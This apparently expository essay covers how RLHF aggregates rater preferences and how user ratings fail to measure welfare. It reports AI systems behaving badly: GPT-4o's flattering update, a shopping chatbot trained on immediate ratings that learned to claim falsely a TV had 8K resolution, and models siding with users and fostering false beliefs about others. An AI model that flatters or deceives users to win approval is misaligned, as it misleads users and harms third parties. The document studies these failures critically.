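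The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt and two answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They adjust the scores until the gaps between them predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
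3. Developers train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

σ(β × [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The temperature β measures how closely choices follow utilities. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is 5, a rater picks the better answer 62 percent of the time when its utility is higher by 0.1, 92 percent when it is higher by 0.5, and over 99 percent when it is higher by 1.

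Developers fit the reward model as if one person had made all the choices. When raters disagree, its scores rank the answers by Borda score, which is the rate at which an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise a higher or lower score would fit the choices better. All answers are compared with the same pool of rivals, so a higher win rate requires a higher score from the reward model. If developers removed the penalty in the third step and let the language model change freely, it would always give the answer with the highest Borda score.

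An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the other 45 prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes, so A wins. Now the developers add a copy of B with a typo, which everyone likes slightly less than B. A still wins 55 percent of its comparisons, but B wins 45 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the copy, an average of 72.5 percent. Training now favours B, although nobody's utility from A or B has changed.

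This problem arises in practice because language models produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide what counts as close. Some developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which would select A here but discards the size of every majority.

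Borda counts also favour answers that few people dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average".

All this assumes that the reward model can score each answer separately. Real reward models score answers by shared features, so they can get even a unanimous preference wrong. For example, a reward model might be able to use only an answer's length. If raters prefer the shorter answer in nine pairs out of ten, the fitted model will always score shorter answers higher, even in the tenth pair, where everyone prefers the longer answer because it contains a necessary warning.

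### When hesitation shows how much people care

Raters' mistakes can provide some information about how strongly they prefer an option, which a simple choice leaves out. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers B will almost never pick A. The table shows the results when 60 raters prefer A by varying amounts, 40 prefer B by 1, and β is 5.

| How much the 60 prefer A | A's share of comparisons | Average utility of A minus that of B |
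|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 56% | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 59% | +0.02 |

When the 60 raters prefer A by only 0.1, they choose A 62 percent of the time and B 38 percent. The other 40 raters choose B almost every time, so B wins more comparisons overall, and training correctly favours it even though most raters prefer A.

The same process could correct the result of the housing referendum. If we divide utilities by 100 to fit the scale, a renter would gain 1 from taller buildings and an owner would lose 0.01. Owners would choose almost at random, and taller buildings would win about 54 percent of comparisons instead of 10 percent of the vote.

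But when the 60 prefer A by 0.5, A wins even though B has the higher average utility, because σ flattens out. A preference of 1 is twice as strong as a preference of 0.5, but it raises the chance that a rater picks the answer they prefer only from 92 to 99 percent. Comparisons select the wrong answer whenever the 60 prefer A by between about 0.32 and 0.67.

Raters also hesitate for reasons other than weak preferences. If the 60 prefer A by only 0.1 but are ten times as careful as the others, with a β of 50, they will pick A 99 percent of the time, and A will win about 60 percent of comparisons. A difference in care between two groups looks the same as a difference in stakes, so this is a new form of the problem of matching one person's units to another's.

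### How much welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of RLHF, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility RLHF achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that developers have unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers. They consider one prompt at a time, so they leave out the mistakes a reward model makes when it generalises to new prompts.

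If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Without a penalty for changing the model, the distortion of RLHF is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, or twice D. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves D itself.

| β | Chance that a rater picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Limit for NLHF (D) | Limit for RLHF without a penalty (D²) |
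|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters make fewer mistakes, because mistakes are the only sign of how strong a preference is. At an error rate of 1 percent, NLHF has a limit of about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same comparisons. In a group of 1,000 raters comparing a long list of answers, 25 might get a value of 1 from one special answer and 0 from each of the others. The remaining 975 might get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. At a β of 5, every pair of answers would split the raters almost exactly in half. The special answer has a total value of 25 and each of the others has 9.75, but the pooled choices don't show which answer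 is special.

NLHF does without scores. It looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each answer, that raters prefer at least half the time to any other policy. If one answer beats every other, NLHF always gives that answer. If majorities go round in a circle, as with the three friends deciding about dinner, it gives each option a third of the time. The proof of its limit is short:

1. Because σ is steepest at zero and then flattens, the chance that a rater prefers x to y is at most ½ + β × [¼u(x) − ℓu(y)], where ℓ = [σ(β) − ½]/β.
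2. Averaging over raters replaces these utilities with average utilities.
3. Raters prefer the NLHF policy to the best policy at least half the time, so a quarter of its average utility must be at least ℓ times that of the best policy.
4. The best policy is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times as good, which equals D.

NLHF can still pick the wrong answer despite this guarantee. With only two answers, it picks the one that wins more comparisons, so it makes the same mistake as RLHF when the 60 raters prefer A by 0.5.

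The methods differ more when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose 970 raters value answers P, Q and R at 0.2, 0 and 1, and another 30 value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between R and either P or Q. At a β of 5, P wins 3.2 percent of its comparisons with R and Q wins 3.6 percent, so Q gets a higher score than P.

If the original model almost never gives R and the penalty keeps R rare, the choice under RLHF is effectively between P and Q. RLHF favours Q, whose average utility is 0.03, over P, whose average is 0.19. About 71 percent of raters would choose P over Q directly, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β, and can be unlimited if developers do not draw the two answers in each pair independently. NLHF keeps its limit of D relative to the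 best policy that the penalty allows. It is still unknown how large RLHF's losses can be when answers appear in the comparisons as often as the original model gives them.

### What else developers can ask

A second comparison from each rater can add information. In the population of 1,000, a rater who has chosen the special answer once would choose it over another rival about 51 percent of the time instead of 50. With enough data, developers could detect the difference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how many people have each set of preferences, as long as developers record who made each choice. But Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and NLHF can still do as badly as D no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

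Developers can measure the strength of preferences in other ways. Halpern and colleagues mention the time raters take to decide. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer, although their offers would depend partly on income, as in quadratic voting.

A model that people use through personal accounts can give them different answers. When the 60 raters prefer A by 0.5, giving everyone B produces an average utility of 0.4, while giving each group its preferred answer produces 0.7. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups, such as those based on age and gender. The method achieves the limit D within every group at once, and nearly eliminates distortion in groups whose members share a favourite answer.

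The researchers tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy was on average 1.08 times as good as the new method, 1.12 times as good as serving coffees at random, and 1.28 times as good as NLHF. Training a single policy for everyone with NLHF was therefore worse for some groups than no training. These results depend on counting one person's rating points as equal to another's.

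### Training for total welfare

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that a rater's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. They infer each rater's weights from that rater's own choices, then average the weights across raters. A model that always gives the answer with the higher average utility maximises total welfare, so it would correctly choose B when the 60 raters prefer A by 0.5.

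They also show that RLHF has the same effect on welfare as picking a random rater for each question and copying that rater's choice, as long as the training questions resemble those the model gets in use. In the same example, the model would give A 56 percent of the time. If raters never made mistakes and each judged an equal share of every kind of question, RLHF would become a random dictatorship, in which each person has an equal chance of deciding.

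The researchers calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose in four sets of real choices. The table gives the loss as a share of the largest possible gain over choosing at random. The last column shows how often their model correctly predicted choices that were not used to fit it.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 87.8% |
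| Answers from AI models | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Groups of people to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Losses were smaller where people agreed more. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the model predicts only 60 percent of those choices and so gives a poor estimate of people's utilities. Only the choices between AI answers, made by 2,387 people, resemble self-regarding judgments, because in the other three sets of choices people were deciding what should happen to someone else.

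Maximising total welfare can leave some people worse off than random answers would. In the data on AI answers, this happened under welfare-maximising training, RLHF and random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore add a minimum welfare level for every person. The best policy then gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

When the 60 raters prefer A by 0.5 and the 40 prefer B by 1, always giving B leaves each of the 60 with 0.25 less utility than a coin toss between the two would. If nobody may lose more than 0.1 relative to the coin toss, the model must give A at least 30 percent of the time, and average utility falls from 0.40 to 0.37. If nobody may lose anything, the model must use the coin toss, and the average is 0.35. Over many questions, a limit on individual losses need not lower the average as much, because someone who loses on one question can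 gain on another. In the data on AI answers, most of the reduction in average utility came from protecting a small number of people.

### Raters who exaggerate

So far every rater has been honest, but training that responds to the strength of preferences rewards exaggeration. The 60 raters with a preference of 0.5 for A would normally choose it 92 percent of the time. If they exaggerated by choosing it 97 percent of the time, developers would infer a preference of 0.7. These raters' estimated total gain would rise from 30 to 42, more than the other raters' 40, and the model would switch to A.

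A random dictatorship gives people no reason to do this because it uses only the direction of their choice. But it loses welfare for the same reason. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like the housing referendum, its worst-case loss has no limit.

Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. In the example with the typo, the 55 raters who prefer A could pretend to like the faulty copy better than B. B's win rate would fall from 72.5 to 45 percent, the copy's would rise to 50, and A would win with 55. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that two methods designed for diverse raters are open to manipulation too. In the worst case, one rater can do unlimited damage by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

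Such manipulation requires raters to know a lot about the training and to care which model results. Many paid raters probably care more about keeping their jobs. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists both payment and influence as motives for misreporting. Raters whose pay depends on agreeing with others have a reason to guess what the others will say.

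### Raters who follow the majority

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conformity in Community Notes, where users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In September 2022, X began scoring raters on whether they agreed with a note's final status, and users needed a high enough score to write notes.

The researchers inferred each user's viewpoint from past ratings. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among the 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes by about 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

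This evidence is only suggestive, because X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Raters judged notes rather than AI answers, and their reward was permission to write notes rather than money. But developers create a similar incentive if they drop raters who often disagree with the rest.

In the researchers' model, a person reports a weighted average of their own opinion and the result they expect, which introduces a shared error. When the 60 raters prefer A by only 0.1, B wins because the other 40 almost always choose it. If those 40, who have the most at stake, expected A to be popular and sided with it in just under a third of their comparisons, their answers would hide how much they cared and A would win.

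Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint, instead of by how often they agree with the majority, so a consistent dissenter keeps full influence. On later Community Notes data, this reduced average prediction error by 5.7 percent. As with votes, weighting by reliability works better for common questions, such as whether a note is helpful, than for self-regarding ones. A rater whose self-regarding answers are inconsistent may be careless or may have little at stake.

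### Who rates which answers

Even honest raters with equal workloads can produce a misleading average if developers choose who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to call health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to call political answers unsafe. Each has time to judge only one answer. If Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one, they will probably label both unsafe. If they swap, they will probably label neither unsafe. Each does the same amount of work either way, so counting participants would not reveal the difference.

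A rater who is equally strict about everything can't be used for this kind of steering, because they add the same number of unsafe labels whichever conversations they rate. Whoever assigns the tasks has to know how each rater's judgments vary with the subject. Liu and colleagues tested whether this can be learned well enough from past judgments. They used recorded opinions from 104 people on the safety of AI conversations, and selected three judgments per person and three per conversation to train a model. They kept workloads and the gender balance of each panel fixed.

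In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 15.6 percent of new conversations as unsafe when assignments were made without regard to past judgments, and 72.4 percent when they were chosen to increase the number of flags. In another split, the figures were 0 and 5 percent. In a second experiment, 48 people rated hazards in road videos, and steering the assignments moved the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

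These judgments concern safety and hazards rather than personal preferences, but the same thing can happen with preferences that vary by subject. If the people developers ask about medicine mostly like short medical answers, and the people they ask about law mostly like long legal answers, the model will learn the average preference of the people asked about each subject, not of everyone.

Assigning tasks at random prevents deliberate steering, but chance still has a large effect in small panels. In a larger safety dataset, models trained on different assignments that ignored past judgments disagreed on 13 percent of new conversations. An organisation that needs some control over who judges what, for example to use raters' expertise, can fix part of the assignment in advance by a rule that ignores their past judgments. In the road experiment, this narrowed the gap between models that Liu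 and colleagues had steered in opposite directions, without reducing anyone's participation.

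## What AI users' ratings of their own experience leave out

An AI model's answer can affect people who never see it. Suppose someone asks for advice after a quarrel with their partner, and the model can give one of two answers. Answer A takes the user's side, which raises the user's welfare by 2 but lowers the partner's by 3. Answer B suggests a compromise that raises each person's welfare by 1. A lowers the couple's total welfare by 1 and B raises it by 2, but a user who rates only their own experience prefers A.

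Users who judge their own gain correctly all pick A, however many of them face this choice, and training then favours A. Users who care about their partners may choose B instead. The couple's average welfare is −0.5 under A and 1 under B, so a user switches to B once their public spirit exceeds 0.4.

A rating given straight after the conversation can leave out the user's own later losses as well as the partner's loss. If the partner stays angry and the user loses 2 over the following month, A is worth nothing to the user overall, and B would have been better for both of them.

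### The user now and the user later

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback.

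OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

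OpenAI's account is a reconstruction, not an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company made several changes at once and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The trial is clearer evidence of a gap between ratings and welfare, because it measured whether people liked the model without measuring whether it was good for them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300.

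The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have actually made a moral judgment or taken an action that was not true to their values, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

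Ratings after actions were low partly because the classifiers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message they sent is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, people who seemed to have acted on such beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Even when users rate a conversation later, they can't account for a mistake they haven't discovered.

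Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The study is therefore good evidence that users often approve of risky conversations, but weaker evidence that they approve because of the risk.

Developers can train a reward model on more than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They took 360 AI-written prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the sets grew. The reward model did not reliably screen out such answers, though it also did not favour them as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest.

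### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

People often misjudge how events will affect them. Conversations with an AI model add a further problem, because a user's rating depends on a prediction of how the answer will affect them, and the answer itself can change that prediction. Suppose a model can give any of 100 answers. Their true worth varies with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the amount by which users overrate or underrate them, independently of their worth. The highest-rated answer will typically be overrated by about 1.8 and worth about 1.8 more than the average answer, while the best of the 100 would be worth 2.5 more than average. All users see the same wording, so they share the error, and training favours the answers they overrate most.

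The loss is greater if the claims that please people also mislead them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this in simulated shopping. A chatbot knew the features of three products, and a customer had to ask about them before deciding whether to buy. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

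An AI model played the customer and rated the chatbot. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. The simulated customer then rated another chatbot after learning how the purchase had turned out, and training on those ratings raised both satisfaction and utility.

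The researchers tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation twice. Between ratings, buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, while people who bought nothing received no new information. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
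| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. But shopping suits this method unusually well, because the outcome is clear and comes quickly, and everyone agrees that a television without the required resolution is the wrong one. Advice about whether to leave a job may take years to prove good or bad, and the user will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

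Liang and colleagues avoid waiting for the real outcome by having an AI model simulate it. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to mislead the customer by raising their hopes. But if the simulation is wrong about careers in general, it would still reward bad career advice.

Collecting ratings later is not enough if users are still asked the same question. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with an AI model that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI model. Throughout the study, people with the affirming model rated their conversations as more helpful than the other users did. But they were less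 satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

The difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, but it suggests that a developer who wants to know how users fare later should ask about their lives as well as about the assistant. Even after three weeks, a question about helpfulness would have favoured the affirming model. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model tended to say its advice was the most objective.

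People can change a rating without having learned anything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer again in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who gave the same short greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

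Developers who collect delayed ratings need a comparison group that rates the answers twice without learning the outcome. Otherwise they may mistake ordinary inconsistency between ratings for an effect of hindsight. Such inconsistency is unlikely to explain the shopping results, because average satisfaction with the second chatbot barely changed between the two ratings.

### The person on the other side of the quarrel

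An assistant often has only the user's account of someone else. *TrustMI* (2026) gives examples such as complaining to a landlord about a neighbour, or deciding what to say to a relative about a loan. The neighbour and the relative bear some of the consequences but don't rate the answer. In the Claude conversations, potential false beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In some answers, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the users' accounts.

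*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often AI models take the user's side. It uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but 11 AI models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined in its newer models.

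The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving AI model for eight turns. All participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

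| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations, approval raised the quality rating by 0.46 points and lowered willingness to repair by 0.49, both on seven-point scales. This matches the pattern of answer A, but the two scales measure different things, so the changes can't be added to find the effect on both people. Similarly, 50 percent of the messages participants wrote to the other person contained an apology or admission of fault after approval, compared with 75 percent after disapproval.

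The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the effect may come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain the omission by saying that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming model with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the affirming model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The evidence that approval and criticism have different effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that approval makes people harsher than they already were.

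That difference still matters to a developer choosing between the two kinds of answer. But neither team asked the other person in the conflict how things had turned out. An apology usually benefits the person who receives it, and the forum had judged that the characters in the imagined conflicts owed one. Nobody had made that judgment about the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

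Assistants can also harm other people when no quarrel is involved. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants designed for one user and finds effects on other people's reputations, relationships and freedom to act as they choose. In one example, an impersonator used an assistant to broadcast false claims about someone. The impersonator would presumably have rated the assistant highly.

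### Facebook's question about the world

In 2020, Facebook collected common-good judgments from users about posts instead of AI answers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook's engineers trained an algorithm to predict these judgments and show people fewer posts they would consider bad.

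The first version reduced the visibility of such posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried a version that covered more posts but demoted each one less. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't make people visit less often, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

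The trial showed that a company can train an algorithm on users' judgments about the common good, much as developers train a reward model. Facebook measured success by whether people saw fewer posts of the kind that users had called bad, so the trial did not test whether those judgments were correct. Visits may have dropped because people missed the posts they had enjoyed, or because they broke a habit they were glad to lose. Some of the students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok might also be glad to lose such a habit.

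Facebook had no agreed way to weigh visits, which reflected what people chose for themselves, against the survey, which reflected what they thought was good for everyone. A developer that adds a question about the common good to its ratings will face the same problem whenever the answers conflict with users' ratings of their own experience.

### Four questions for raters

Developers can ask about the user's experience now, the user's experience later, or the effects on other people. They can ask either the user or the people affected about those effects.

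| Question | What it captures | Who can answer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is this answer for you? | Immediate usefulness and comfort | Any user | It rewards flattery and false promises |
| How did things turn out for you? | Consequences for the user | Users who acted on the answer and know the result | Replies come late, and users may not discover their mistakes |
| How will this affect the other people involved? | Effects on others, as the user sees them | Any user who knows those people | The user knows one side, and the answer may have biased them further |
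| How did this affect you? | The other person's own gain or loss | The person affected | They are hard to find and may not know that AI was involved |

Asking users how things turned out can capture some harm to others, if that harm later affects the user. In the opening example, the partner's anger left the user worse off by 2, so a later self-regarding rating would favour B. Among the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written or coached, many had sent them to partners or relatives and damaged the relationship. This works less well when the people harmed are strangers. Someone who wins a refund with a dishonest complaint may never hear from the shop assistant who got the blame.

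Users can make useful common-good judgments without knowing exactly how much a partner would lose. The user in the opening example will judge B better for the couple if they know the other three values and realise that A would hurt the partner at all. But A may convince them that it wouldn't. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". A developer could reduce this bias by giving the same conflict to raters who weren't involved in it, like the members of the Reddit forum, although these raters would also hear only one side.

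Which advice ranks highest can change with the question raters are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to rank replies to posts about self-discipline, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-term benefit. AI models beat popular human comments on both questions, and by more on long-term benefit. In a second study, human comments that an AI model had polished ranked first overall, but polished AI comments ranked first for long-term benefit. The raters were predicting what would help a stranger, and nobody checked whether it did, so the study doesn't show which question gives the more accurate ranking.

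Raters may also be swayed by qualities they weren't asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research which found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them, and that models trained to imitate human ratings favour longer answers. Even if a developer asks which answer is best for everyone, raters may choose the long, confident one that agrees with them.

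### Keeping users' own ratings and adding to them

Users know things about their own lives that other raters don't, such as whether a suggested sentence for telling their father about an illness sounds like them. Warmth also isn't always a fault. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several aspects of sycophancy and finds that people respond well to an assistant's excitement but not to its obsequiousness. The same qualities can make an assistant seem both understanding and sycophantic, so a developer who removed everything that resembled flattery might also remove support that helps people.

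Self-regarding questions also leave less room for raters' politics. A rater asked whether an answer about immigration is good for everyone may mark it down if it favors the side they vote against. If the developer pools such ratings, the model will learn the politics of the raters hired. Facebook had a related problem with two other tools, one to correct false news and one to demote posts that attract hateful comments. Employees told Roose and colleagues that policy staff had blocked or limited both tools because the tools would mostly have affected right-wing publishers or their readers, though a Facebook executive disputed this.

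Sharma and colleagues add that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgment for the user's can disempower them even if the intent is good. This is a good reason not to let outside raters decide what a user should want from life, but a weaker reason to ignore the partner, who also has a life to lead and had no part in the conversation.

AI developers could rely on immediate ratings for most programming help and collect later ratings for personal advice. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of the Claude conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures cover only risks to the user, however, and a program that works perfectly for its user can still harm someone else.

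Written principles can protect people who are affected by an AI's answers but can't be asked about them. Anthropic's principles for Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect others. Under these principles, Claude should consider how many people a harm would affect and whether they consented. The principles don't forbid every answer that might hurt someone, because refusing to help also has downsides. A strict ban would reject answer A, but it would also reject an answer worth 10 to the user and −1 to the partner.

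Principles help only if they affect training and testing. When OpenAI released the flattering update, its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. The company has since promised to add such a test, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default, which would bring in judgments about the common good from people other than its raters.

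Principles don't measure how much an answer helps or harms anyone. To measure that, a developer would have to ask the people affected, though a sample of them would be enough. Suppose a developer recruits 200 couples, gives half of them answer A and half answer B, and later asks each partner how things turned out. If the partners' reports have a standard deviation of 5, the estimated difference between the two answers will typically be off by about 0.7, while the true difference for partners is 4. The developer could then train a second model to predict partners' reports and add its scores to the users' own, if both used the same scale. Users would have to rate only their own experience, because otherwise the partners' losses would count twice.

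Couples who volunteer together probably get on better than many couples who need advice, so the panel could understate the harm. It could also count harms that should not matter. If an answer helps someone leave a controlling partner, that partner may truthfully report a large loss. Simply adding up the reported gains and losses would count that loss against the answer. Excluding it would require a moral judgment, as would excluding losses from envy or malice.
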